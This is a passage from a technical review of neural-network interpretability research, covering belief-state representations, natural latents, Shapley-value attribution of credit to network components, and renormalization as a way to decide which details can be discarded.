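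Piotrowski and colleagues found this approximation in one-layer transformers. After the attention step, the activations formed a fractal that differed from the belief-state fractal but closely matched the one predicted by the formula. The MLP block then transformed it into the belief-state fractal. The researchers do not fully explain how the MLP does this, and the formula fits less well when the probability of a matching token is below about 0.2 or above about 0.6.

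The theory also predicts how strongly a head attends to a token n steps back. If x is the probability of moving from the current state to each of the others, attention should decay as (1 − 3x)ⁿ. At x = 0.15, each step back should multiply attention by 0.55, and the measured attention closely matched this prediction.

When x is above ⅓, the process usually leaves its current state. The latest token is still evidence for its matching state, but the token before it is evidence against its matching state, and the sign keeps alternating for earlier tokens. A single attention head cannot produce this pattern because attention weights are never negative. As expected, transformers with one head performed worse on such data, and those with two heads used them to push the representation in opposite directions. This supports the theory more strongly than the resemblance between two pictures does, because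 few interpretability results derive the number of components a network needs from its data alone.

### Many hidden variables at once

A belief about n hidden states takes n − 1 dimensions, and natural language must involve more hidden states than any residual stream has dimensions. But if the hidden state consists of separate parts, a network could keep a low-dimensional belief about each part.

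To test whether networks do this, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five processes side by side and merged their outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 432, with nothing in the data to mark the five parts. Each process has a three-dimensional hidden state, so one joint belief about all five would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs would vary in only 5 × 2 = 10.

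After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, whereas a joint belief would have needed 135. The main network's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for a joint belief, but networks with 480 dimensions gave similar results. The five beliefs occupied roughly perpendicular planes.

Keeping a separate belief about each part loses no accuracy as long as each token updates every part independently. To break this independence, Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer who cannot tell which tokens are noise has to revise all five beliefs jointly. The networks' representations still settled into about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed near 10 dimensions with 20% noise but later expanded with more noise, which suggests that training favours separate beliefs at first even when they reduce accuracy.

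This specifies which parts to study, namely one subspace for each hidden variable in the data. An SAE picks out different parts because it looks for separate directions that are rarely active, whereas the activations within each of these planes vary all the time and point in many directions.

### When nobody knows the true process

Any source of tokens can be written as an HMM if the HMM can have infinitely many states, so the theory applies to language in principle. But calculating the ideal beliefs requires knowing the process that generates the tokens, and nobody knows that process for English. Researchers have tried several workarounds.

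One approach is to hide a known process in ordinary-looking text. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a Gemma model write 400,000 short documents while steering it along one of eight unrelated SAE directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and about every 20 tokens the active direction changed to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter model on the text. An ideal observer could identify the current direction 76% of the time, and a linear probe of the trained model could do so 58% of the time. The probe explained 49% of the variance in the ideal observer's beliefs, but the figure was still 41% on the same documents for a model trained on text in which the direction jumped at random. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising eight styles of text, and only a small part comes from learning how the hidden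 variable moves.

Another approach is to put the output of a hidden Markov model (HMM) into the prompt of an existing language model, which has to infer the process as it reads. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) found the ideal belief in linear form in Qwen-3-1.7B, along with a noisy version of the fractal. When they replaced activations with ones from a different sequence, the model's predictions shifted to match the new belief. But the candidate algorithm whose internal quantities most strongly affected the output was a predictor that uses only the last few tokens. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models approximate the ideal without step-by-step inference. In OLMo-2-1B, a probe could also read the belief, but even replacing the whole activation vector did not move the prediction towards the new belief. A belief that depends mainly on recent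 tokens can be decoded from any good record of those tokens, so a successful probe is weak evidence that a model tracks the belief.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. As the mean changed, the activations moved along a curve. Steering in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 made the predictions too spread out at the halfway point, while following the curve kept them closer to the right shape. They conclude that linear pictures of beliefs are often inadequate. But a linear code on the simplex of beliefs would produce a similar spread. The point halfway between certainty about 300 and certainty about 700 represents the belief that the mean is one or the other, and the resulting mixture has a standard deviation of 224 instead of 100. A curved path is therefore compatible with a linear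 code for the probabilities.

The evidence is much thinner for natural text. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked a model after each sentence of a story how happy, sad or frightening it was. Linear probes predicted the answers from the activations, and steering the activations changed the answers. But the answers are the model's own ratings, and there is no ideal belief to compare them with.

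Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for simplexes without knowing what they might represent, and found 13 groups of SAE features whose joint activity filled a triangle or a tetrahedron (*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*). Such a shape can arise by accident if separate features cover different regions of it, so Levinson tested whether position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Five groups passed at least one of two versions of this test, and none of three random groups did.

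One of the five groups, whose corners seemed to represent grammatical person, also had the highest score, 0.42, when Levinson steered the model towards its corners. But a random group reached 0.36. The grammatical-person group also passed only near the corners and failed in the middle of the triangle, where a mixed belief should matter most. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary and says that confirming it would require text with reliable labels for the hidden variables.

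### Natural latents: concepts that carry over

Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same data. Two predictors could therefore make the same prediction for every token while tracking different hidden variables, and their predictions would not show which variables a researcher should look for. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent's concept can be expressed in terms of a second agent's concepts, whatever those concepts are.

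Their setting has two observed variables, X₁ and X₂, such as the detailed states of two distant regions of a gas. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about both, but may explain them with different unobserved, or *latent*, variables. Two conditions matter:

- *Mediation*: once the latent variable is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent. It accounts for everything they have in common.
- *Redundancy*: the latent variable can be worked out from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

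A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to being one. Either of two regions of the gas is enough to measure the temperature, and given the temperature, the molecules in one region reveal almost nothing else about those in the other.

Wentworth and Lorell first prove that any variable satisfying mediation determines any variable satisfying redundancy. Whatever X₁ and X₂ share has to pass through the mediating variable, and a redundant variable consists entirely of what they share. So if Alice's concept is a natural latent and Bob's satisfies mediation, Alice's is a function of Bob's.

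The converse also holds, so only this kind of concept has this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. For Alice's concept to be a function of Bob's in both cases, it must be recoverable from each observation alone, which is the redundancy condition.

### Two batches of coin flips

The conditions rarely hold exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell prove versions that allow errors, measured in bits. In their example, someone flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Before the first flip, every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

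The coin's bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the two batches are independent once the bias is known. The majority in the first batch nearly satisfies redundancy. The first batch determines it completely, and the second batch alone leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about it. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of ½. These coins make up 6% of the possibilities and leave up to one bit of uncertainty.

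The theorem implies that the uncertainty left about the majority once the bias is known is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, or about 0.12 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

The majority is still not a natural latent. The two batches share nearly 4 bits of information, and the majority accounts for less than 1 bit of that, so it falls far short of satisfying mediation. The bias is a better candidate, at least when rounded to a precision that 1,000 flips can support. In *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, Millidge (2021) instead treats a summary as good or bad only relative to the questions someone wants to answer. By that standard, the majority is a perfect summary for someone who only wants to know which side came up more often.

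Some variables have no natural latent between them. In the earlier example, a coin and a copy that is wrong one time in ten share 0.53 bits of information, but only a constant can be determined with certainty from each one alone. The coin satisfies mediation, but someone who sees only the copy still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the coin.

### What remains untested

Given the belief state, the past and future are independent. The belief state therefore satisfies the mediation condition and must determine any natural latent of the past and future. In the Zero-One-Random process, the position in the cycle is such a latent, because a long enough stretch of either the past or the future reveals it. In Mess3, the tokens never fully determine the hidden state, so there is no exact equivalent.

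Experimenters have found belief states in trained networks, but Wentworth and Lorell report no experiments on networks. They cite signs that different models develop similar representations, and suggest that systems with limited capacity will tend to use natural latents because these are the smallest variables that satisfy mediation. The argument is plausible, but they do not prove it.

A direct test would start with two parts of the input, such as two halves of a document. The experimenter would look for a variable in one model's activations that makes the halves independent and can be recovered from either half, then try to read the same variable from a second model. The choice of parts affects the answer, and measuring independence between long passages of text runs into the same estimation problems as the information bottleneck. The theorem also requires the two models to make exactly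 the same predictions, which real models never do. Even if they did, Wentworth and Lorell prove only that a translation between the models' concepts exists, and set no limit on how complicated it might be.

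## Dividing credit among components: the Shapley value

Belief states and natural latents are meant to help researchers decide which variables to look for in a network. Once researchers have a list of components, they can use the Shapley value to calculate how much of the network's performance to credit to each one. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group of people earn together. Machine-learning researchers later adopted it to explain which inputs a model relies on, and then applied it to the model's internal components.

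### Components as players

The components are the players in a game. Any set S of components is called a coalition, and its payoff v(S) is the network's performance when all components outside S are ablated. Researchers usually shift v so that it is zero when every component is ablated.

Now suppose they restore the components one at a time in a random order. Each restoration changes the performance by some amount, the component's *marginal contribution*. Its Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders. For component i in a network of n components,

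φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that leave out i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The main argument for this formula is that no other division satisfies all four of these axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the performance of the whole network.
- **Null player:** a component that makes no difference to any coalition gets zero.
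- **Symmetry:** two components that make the same difference to every coalition get the same value.
- **Additivity:** if the payoff is the sum of two other payoffs, each component's value is the sum of its values for those two.

Additivity lets researchers compute Shapley values for each test example separately and then average them. But the exact calculation requires the payoffs of all 2ⁿ coalitions of n players. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm*, put the practical limit at 20 to 25 players.

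### OR, AND and a plain sum

Three small networks illustrate what the averaging does. Each has two components and a full performance of 1. In the OR network, either component alone is enough. In the AND network, both are necessary. In the third, each component adds ½ whether or not the other is present.

| Network | Loss from ablating one | Gain from restoring one alone | Shapley value of each | Dividend of the pair |
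|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | ½ | −1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | ½ | +1 |
| Sum | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 |

Ablating one component at a time would suggest that nothing in the OR network matters and that each half of the AND network is responsible for the entire performance. The Shapley values avoid both mistakes and add up to 1, but they are the same for all three networks. With two players there are only two orders, so each Shapley value is the average of the loss and the gain in the table, and averaging hides the differences between the networks.

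The last column restores the distinction. A *Harsanyi dividend*, named after the economist John Harsanyi, is the part of a coalition's payoff that remains after subtracting the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it. For a pair, it is v(1,2) − v(1) − v(2). The Shapley value splits every dividend equally among the coalition's members:

φᵢ = Σ Δ(T)/|T|

where Δ(T) is the dividend of coalition T and the sum runs over all coalitions that include i. In the OR network, each component has a dividend of 1 by itself and gives up half of the pair's −1. In the AND network, each has 0 by itself and receives half of the pair's +1.

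The sign of a dividend depends on whether we measure a coalition by adding its components to an empty network or by removing them from the full one. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) describes the *dual* game, in which a coalition's payoff is the performance that the full network loses without it. Removing either OR component alone doesn't change performance, but removing both lowers it by 1, so the pair's dividend in the dual game is +1. For AND, it is −1. The Shapley values are the same in both games.

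Two groups of components cannot necessarily replace each other just because ablating both does less damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. The AND network even has this shortfall, since ablating either component does damage of 1 and ablating both also does damage of 1. In the OR network, a clear case of redundancy, the joint damage exceeds the sum. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) takes a shortfall as a sign of redundancy. It ablates attention heads and MLP neurons, separately and together, in several medical language models. In one of them, AlphaMed-8B, the joint damage was about 24% below the sum.

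### Backup heads

GPT-2 small contains something like the OR network. Given the text "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads called name movers help write that name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the model's score for "Mary" exceeded its score for "John". Ablating all three name movers lowered this difference only from 2.57 to 2.29.

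The reason is that eight other heads compensate. Their direct contribution to the margin rose from 0.57 to 1.68 when the name movers were ablated. When Gong and colleagues held these backup heads at their original outputs, the margin dropped by a further 0.57. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component under any method that scores components one at a time in the intact network. In the OR network, for example, the loss from ablating either component alone is zero, just as it would be for a component that did nothing. The Shapley value avoids this problem because in some orders the backup joins before the head it replaces.

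The Shapley value does not show which component normally contributes to performance. Suppose a primary head achieves a performance of 1 by itself, its backup achieves 0.8 by itself, and the two together achieve 1. Their Shapley values are 0.6 and 0.4. A reader who saw only the 0.4 could not tell whether the head was a dormant backup or contributed 40% of the performance on every input.

Gong and colleagues measure each head's effect with the name movers present and again with them removed, then rank the heads by how much the effect increases. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when they ranked heads by ordinary single ablation. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure was 40%, so the method detects backups for a particular part of the circuit and not just signs of general damage.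 The method requires knowing the primary heads in advance. In tests on other mechanisms, the scores agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also uses two measurements instead of one average. Most methods for finding circuits start with a normal run and replace activations with ones from a slightly altered prompt. These methods find AND gates in full but at best part of an OR gate. Starting with the altered prompt and restoring normal activations has the opposite weakness. The paper runs both tests and classifies each connection by which of them detect it.

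In the same GPT-2 circuit, OR gates almost always joined connections with the same function, as one would expect of backups, while AND gates joined connections with different functions. The fuller circuits' additional parts matter when other parts fail, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these circuits reproduce the model's normal behaviour no better than ordinary ones do.

### Neuron Shapley

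In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) applied the Shapley value to large image models. Their players were filters, small pattern detectors that a network applies across a whole image. Inception-v3 has 17,216 filters. To remove a filter, they fixed its output at its average over a set of images, without retraining the network.

Evaluating 2¹⁷²¹⁶ coalitions is infeasible, so they took three shortcuts. First, they sampled random orders instead of using all of them. Second, they removed filters one at a time and stopped once performance fell below a threshold, counting the remaining contributions as zero. Third, they treated the search for the 100 most important filters as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler must find the best slot machines in as few plays as possible. They kept sampling only the filters whose estimates were still too uncertain to tell whether they belonged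 in the top 100. The second and third shortcuts each reduced the computation about tenfold.

A small number of filters turned out to be critical:

| Filters removed from Inception-v3 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| 20 at random | 74% |
| 10 with the highest Shapley values | 38% |
| 20 with the highest Shapley values | 8% |

Removing the top 30 filters reduced the model's accuracy to chance. When filters were ranked by neuron conductance, a competing gradient-based method, it took about twice as many to cause a similar drop.

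The payoff can be any measurable quantity. For a network that classified faces by gender, Ghorbani and Zou used accuracy on a balanced set of faces. Removing the filters with the most negative Shapley values raised accuracy for Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%, with little loss on the original data. In another experiment, they looked for filters that an attacker exploits when making tiny changes to an image. Removing 16 of them cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, and accuracy on ordinary images from 74% to 67%. An attacker who knew about the removal could still design a new attack.

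These results are useful, but the computed values are not quite those defined by the Shapley formula. In a random order, a component is equally likely to join at any position, so half of the terms in the average come from networks with fewer than half of their components. The second shortcut sets most of these terms to zero. If it really cuts computation by a factor of ten, Inception-v3 must stop working after losing a small part of its filters, and the values mainly reflect what each filter does when most of the others are present. That may be the more interesting quantity, but the axioms do not single it out.

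To show that the formula takes interactions into account, Ghorbani and Zou mention two neurons that help when both are present or both are absent, and do harm when only one is present. Suppose performance is 1 when both or neither are present, and 0 when only one is. Adding either neuron first lowers performance by 1, and adding it second raises performance by 1, so each has a Shapley value of zero. Even though the calculation includes every case, these neurons get the same value as two neurons that do nothing.

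### Images as payoffs

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, extended the method to outputs with many dimensions. If a network generates a picture, they calculate a component's Shapley value for every pixel. These values form a picture, which they call a Shapley Mode, that shows what the component contributes.

Dixit and colleagues tried this on a face-generating network with 1,987 filters. Filters in the first layer contributed to large features of the face, and later ones to edges and textures. The three filters in the last layer produced red, green and blue. They then grouped filters with similar contributions and removed whole groups. Removing the group for brown hair made a face blond, and removing the group for teeth turned an open smile into a closed one. The network did not leave a gap where the teeth had been, so a map of what a component contributes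 does not reliably show what will be missing without it.

Dixit and colleagues also scored the 256 experts in Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts language model, on arithmetic, language identification and capital cities. Scoring them with 1,000 random orders took almost nine days on one graphics processor. One expert in the first layer was important for every task. On a set of school-level maths problems, where the model scored about 65%, removing the 70 experts with the lowest values for arithmetic reduced accuracy by 14%, and removing the 40 with the highest reduced it to zero. Dixit and colleagues say their method shows what each unit does but not how.

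### Attention heads

With few enough heads, no sampling is necessary. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, chose ten heads from the GPT-2 circuit for completing names and measured all 1,024 coalitions. For every pair, they compared the joint contribution with the sum of the two separate ones, in each of the 256 possible settings of the other eight heads. They kept the largest excess as the pair's synergy and the largest shortfall as its redundancy. Averaged over pairs with the same roles, some of the results were:

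| Roles of the two heads | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 |
| Both name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 |

Duplicate-token heads detect the repeated name, and S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from it. The bottom row is the most informative because it shows that name movers strengthen each other in some settings and replace each other in others. A single signed number for the pair would combine these two effects. But keeping only the extremes gives a lot of weight to unusual settings that may never arise in the intact model.

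Aghilar and colleagues also prove that scores for pairs can miss joint effects altogether. Pairwise synergy has the same problem when a target records whether an odd number of three switches are on. In that example, some standard pair scores are zero for every pair, and others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as values of ¼ or −¼. The full list of Harsanyi dividends would show that the effect belongs to all three switches, but even ten heads have 1,023 dividends.

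In *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, Bouchaffra (2026) calculated dividends for a different payoff. For each of 500 maths problems, Bouchaffra recorded which token each head attended to most at every position. The payoff of a set of heads was the entropy of these records, which has no direct connection to the model's performance.

Nearly every pair of heads in the first layer of the language model BERT had a dividend of about 6.215, which Bouchaffra interprets as high redundancy. But 6.215 is the natural logarithm of 500, and any two heads would get this value if no two problems gave the same record, regardless of what the heads do. The paper also gives the pair dividend the opposite sign from its own general definition, so a head's score rises when it shares information with other heads, although it should fall.

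When Bouchaffra removed the 20% of GPT-2's heads with the lowest scores, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38 for random removal. When 12% of the heads or fewer were removed, random removal sometimes did better. Random removal is also a weak baseline, and Bouchaffra did not compare the method with ordinary ablation.

Simpler scores are still used partly because exact Shapley values take so much computation. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) treats whole layers as players, but an exact calculation for 32 layers would still take 32 × 2³² evaluations, or about 137 billion. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) scores heads by masking them one at a time, which cannot detect when one head backs up another.

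Shapley values reported for attention heads do not always measure the heads' effects on the language model. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026), the values describe a separate classifier trained on measurements of the heads. A high value means that a head is informative to the classifier, but the language model might work just as well without that head.

### Interactions as symbolic concepts

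Quanshi Zhang's research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has made the strongest claim for Harsanyi dividends, that they reveal a network's concepts. In *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2023) treated parts of the input, such as the words of a sentence, as players. They masked every combination of these parts and calculated the dividends. Most were close to zero, and a small number were enough to approximate the network's output on all the masked versions of the input. The group calls each of these remaining interactions a symbolic concept. It later proved that interactions must be sparse under certain assumptions, mainly about how a network's confidence declines as more of the input is masked.

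A ten-word sentence has 1,024 masked versions and 1,024 dividends (counting the empty set). The dividends reproduce the outputs exactly for any function, so only the sparsity in this result is evidence about the network.

Sparsity also depends on how one counts interactions. An AND of ten inputs has one non-zero dividend, while an OR of the same inputs, an equally simple rule, has 1,023, all of them 1 or −1. In the dual game, these counts are reversed. Zhang's group responded by dividing the output into an AND part and an OR part and searching for the division with the fewest interactions. This helps, but part of the sparsity then comes from the search.

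Calling an interaction a concept is a further claim. If masking "green" and "thumb" together has a large joint effect, the network treats the phrase differently from its separate words, but this doesn't show whether any component represents gardening. Two networks that give the same outputs have the same interactions between inputs, even if their internal mechanisms are completely different. To learn about the mechanism, researchers would have to use components as the players, and interactions that are sparse among words may not be sparse among heads or neurons.

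### What replaces an absent component

The axioms say how to divide a payoff but not how to define it, and v(S) depends on what researchers put in place of the ablated components. The two-switch network from the first section computes y = h₁ − 2h₂. When one switch is on, h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 and the output is 1. The credit for this correct answer depends entirely on the replacement:

| Replacement for an absent neuron | Value of h₁ | Value of h₂ | Total to divide |
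|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Its average over the four inputs (1 for h₁, ¼ for h₂) | 0 | ½ | ½ |

Both rows satisfy every axiom, but the first neuron gets all the credit when removed activations are replaced with zeros, and the second gets it all when they are replaced with averages. The second neuron gets credit in that case because its activation is lower than usual, so it subtracts less.

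Researchers use many versions of the Shapley value to divide credit among a model's inputs. The results differ so much that Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call the uniqueness theorem "meaningless". One popular version averages the model's output over data points that match the known features. This can give credit to features that the model ignores if they are correlated with features it uses. In a model that predicts the progress of diabetes, seven of the ten features had no influence, but this method gave them non-zero values. The same would happen with activations inside a network, which are often strongly correlated.

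They solve this by fixing one reference input and taking the missing values from it. They prove that the resulting method, Baseline Shapley, is the only one that satisfies a somewhat longer list of axioms. Someone still has to choose the reference, but they see this as useful flexibility. For example, an explanation meant to tell a rejected loan applicant what to change should use a reference that matches the applicant in everything that nobody can change, such as age. Aghilar and colleagues likewise treat the choice of replacement as part of the question and recommend reporting how much the results depend on it.

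This reply also works well for components, if researchers state the question. Replacing a head's activation with one from a prompt about different people tests whether the head carries information about the name. Replacing it with zero tests whether the model needs the head at all. But while people can usually judge whether a reference input is sensible, few can say what a sensible activation looks like. Removing hundreds of components at once may also produce combinations of activations that the rest of the network has never received.

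### Credit and the arrangement of parts

Some fast methods calculate Shapley values for one layer at a time and pass the credit back through the network. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the result depends on how the network arranges its computation. For example, the product x₁x₂x₃ is symmetric in its inputs, so when all three are 1 and the reference is 0, each should get ⅓. If one layer multiplies x₁ by x₂ and the next multiplies the result by x₃, however, the method gives ½ to x₃ and ½ to the intermediate product, which it then splits into ¼ each for x₁ and x₂. If the network multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, x₁ gets ½ instead. More generally, Ancona and colleagues state that Shapley values do not obey a chain rule.

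For inputs, this is a defect. Ancona and colleagues' requirements include *implementation invariance*, which means that each input must receive the same credit in any two networks that compute the same function. Researchers who study components cannot adopt that requirement, because they want to explain the implementation.

A related problem remains even if analysts calculate the values for the whole network at once. Suppose three components are all necessary. As three players, they get ⅓ each, so the first two together get ⅔. If an analyst counts the first two as one component, that component gets ½. Grouping is a convenient way to score several tokens together, and *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) recommends it for that purpose. But it also makes the credit depend on how the analyst chooses the parts, and the Shapley value provides no criterion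 for that choice.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that attention weights, which many researchers had read as a measure of how much each token matters, cannot be Shapley values. Since Shapley values must add up to the payoff, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky take the payoff to be the total attention from the tokens in a coalition. The attention weights from each token sum to 1, so every token would contribute the same amount and have the same Shapley value. But some tokens receive more attention than others, so the attention they receive cannot be their Shapley value.

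The argument depends on that choice of payoff, because any list of numbers is the Shapley value of the game in which each coalition's payoff is the sum of its members' numbers. The same exception applies to their proof that scores from removing one player at a time are almost never Shapley values. These scores equal the Shapley values in the "sum" network above, and Ancona and colleagues prove that the two always agree for linear models with a reference of zero. The practical lesson still holds, because real networks are not sums and an attention weight does not measure an effect on performance.

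Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's positive result has the same limitation. *Attention flow* treats attention weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much could flow from each token to the output. Within one layer, these flows are Shapley values when the payoff is the total flow. But they calculate the flow once and then add up the tokens' shares. The payoff is therefore again a sum in which no token's contribution depends on the others, so it lacks the interactions that made the Shapley value attractive.

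### Impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general result that holds whatever the reference. For reasonably flexible models, any method that satisfies efficiency and additivity can do no better than random guessing on some common questions about a model, such as whether a small increase in a feature will raise or lower the output.

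A simplified case shows the difficulty. Let a neuron's activation be a = 1 and its replacement be 0, and compare two ways in which the output could depend on it:

f(a) = a

g(a) = 3a − 2a²

Both functions equal 0 at a = 0 and 1 at a = 1, so the neuron's Shapley value is 1 for both. But a slight increase in the activation raises f and lowers g. Efficiency ties the Shapley value to the difference between the function's outputs at two points, and a flexible function can take any values elsewhere.

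The theorems are about inputs, but this example does not depend on that. Shapley values cannot be relied on to predict the effect of strengthening a feature by steering. The objection is weaker for complete removal, because the replacement is then one of the two points that the Shapley value compares. Even so, the Shapley value averages over many networks with other parts missing, so it can differ from the effect of removing a component from the intact network. In the OR network, removing one component from the intact network has no effect, but that component's Shapley value is ½.

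Bilodeau and colleagues advise researchers to define the question first and then test the model directly. Direct testing is often practical for components. For example, a researcher with ten candidate heads for steering can try each one.

### Are fairness axioms about explanation?

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-Value-Based Explanations as Feature Importance Measures*, doubt that the axioms express what people want from an explanation. They argue that the Shapley value has mathematical problems as a measure of importance, and that fixing them introduces other requirements, such as causal reasoning. Even with these fixes, they argue, it does not suit the purposes for which people seek explanations.

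The need for causal reasoning is less of an obstacle inside a network, because researchers know every connection between the components and can intervene on any of them, whereas they often do not know how a loan applicant's features influence one another. The doubt about the axioms still applies fully. People who have earned money together need a division that adds up to the total, because somebody has to receive every dollar, but an explanation of the AND network does not have to add up in this way. Saying that each component contributes half satisfies efficiency and symmetry, but the network never performs at half its level. It is shorter and more accurate to say that both components are necessary.

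The null-player axiom is closer to something an explanation needs, since it rules out credit for components that do nothing. However, a component can have a value of zero without being a null player, as with the two neurons that help only when both are present or both are absent. A value of zero proves that a component is irrelevant only if adding components can never reduce performance, as is the case for attention flow. Real networks do not always meet this condition, since Dixit and colleagues found an expert in Mixtral whose removal slightly improved the model's accuracy.

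*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) makes explicit a further assumption of its uniqueness proof, that an explanation depends on the model only through the game. For components, the game is the table of payoffs for all coalitions. Two networks with the same table therefore have the same explanation, even if one recalls a stored answer and the other calculates it.

Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that nobody could read such a table for thousands of components, so some summary is necessary, and the Shapley value at least has known properties. Ghorbani and Zou's removal experiments support them, since the Shapley ranking found critical filters that competing rankings missed. This is a strong argument for using the Shapley value to choose which components to study or remove. But the argument rests on results, so a ranking without the axioms would be just as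 good if it found the same filters with less computation.

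## Renormalization: which details can be discarded

A Shapley ranking can help researchers choose which components to study, but it gives no rule for how many of the others they can safely ignore. Physicists have such a rule for some materials. In *renormalization*, they remove fine detail from a description step by step and track which quantities still matter. A few quantities, such as temperature, are enough to predict a magnet's large-scale behaviour, even though it contains a vast number of atoms. Some researchers hope to use a similar procedure to determine what an explanation of a neural network can leave out and how large the resulting error could be.

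### Block spins

The *Ising model* is a simple model of a magnet. Each site on a grid has a spin, v, which is either +1 (up) or −1 (down), and neighbouring spins tend to align. The probability of a whole configuration is

P(v) = e^(−H(v)) / Z, with H(v) = −J Σ vᵢvⱼ

where the sum runs over neighbouring pairs, J is the strength of their coupling relative to the temperature, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. H is the energy function, or *Hamiltonian*. When J is large (a low temperature), nearly all the spins align, and when J is small they are almost random. On a two-dimensional grid, the change happens at a critical point, where J is about 0.44 and there are aligned patches of every size.

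To renormalize the grid, a physicist divides it into blocks of 2 × 2 spins and replaces each block with a single *block spin*, the average of the four. The physicist then rescales, taking the distance between blocks as the new unit of length and adjusting the other units so that the new grid can be compared with the old one. Repeating both steps shrinks a grid of 32 × 32 spins to 16 × 16 and then to 8 × 8. The block spins also influence one another, and the aim is to follow how their couplings change from step to step.

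For a one-dimensional chain of spins there is an exact version, in which the physicist sums over every second spin instead of averaging. In a long chain, the correlation between neighbours is tanh J, and between spins two places apart it is tanh² J. Once every second spin is gone, spins that were two places apart are neighbours, so the new coupling J′ satisfies

tanh J′ = tanh² J

A coupling of 1 falls to 0.66, then 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01. The remaining spins keep exactly the correlations they had before. Spins that are far enough apart behave almost like independent coin tosses.

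A coupling of zero is a *fixed point*, a description that further steps leave unchanged. Near a fixed point, each step typically multiplies a small deviation by a constant factor. A quantity is *relevant* if that factor is larger than 1 in absolute value, *irrelevant* if it is smaller than 1, and *marginal* if it is exactly 1. After ten steps, a quantity that doubles each time has grown 1,024-fold, while one that halves has shrunk to less than a thousandth of its original size. Systems that differ only in irrelevant quantities approach the same fixed point and behave alike on large scales. Physicists call this *universality*.

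*Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng, 2019) explains Kenneth Wilson's finding that almost all the couplings in a typical quantum field theory are irrelevant, so a handful of parameters is enough at large scales. Renormalization and causal emergence both merge detailed states into coarse ones, but with renormalization a physicist can calculate how quickly the effect of each omitted detail fades. This makes renormalization attractive for interpretability.

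### From magnets to Boltzmann machines

Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, argued that a kind of neural network called a *restricted Boltzmann machine* (RBM) does something like renormalization. An RBM has a layer of visible units, v, and a layer of hidden units, h, with connections only between the two layers. Each unit is on or off, like a spin. The probability of a joint configuration is proportional to e^(−E(v,h)), where E is an energy function. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the KL divergence between the distribution of the data and that of the visible units. Engineers can stack RBMs by using the hidden units of one as the data for the next.

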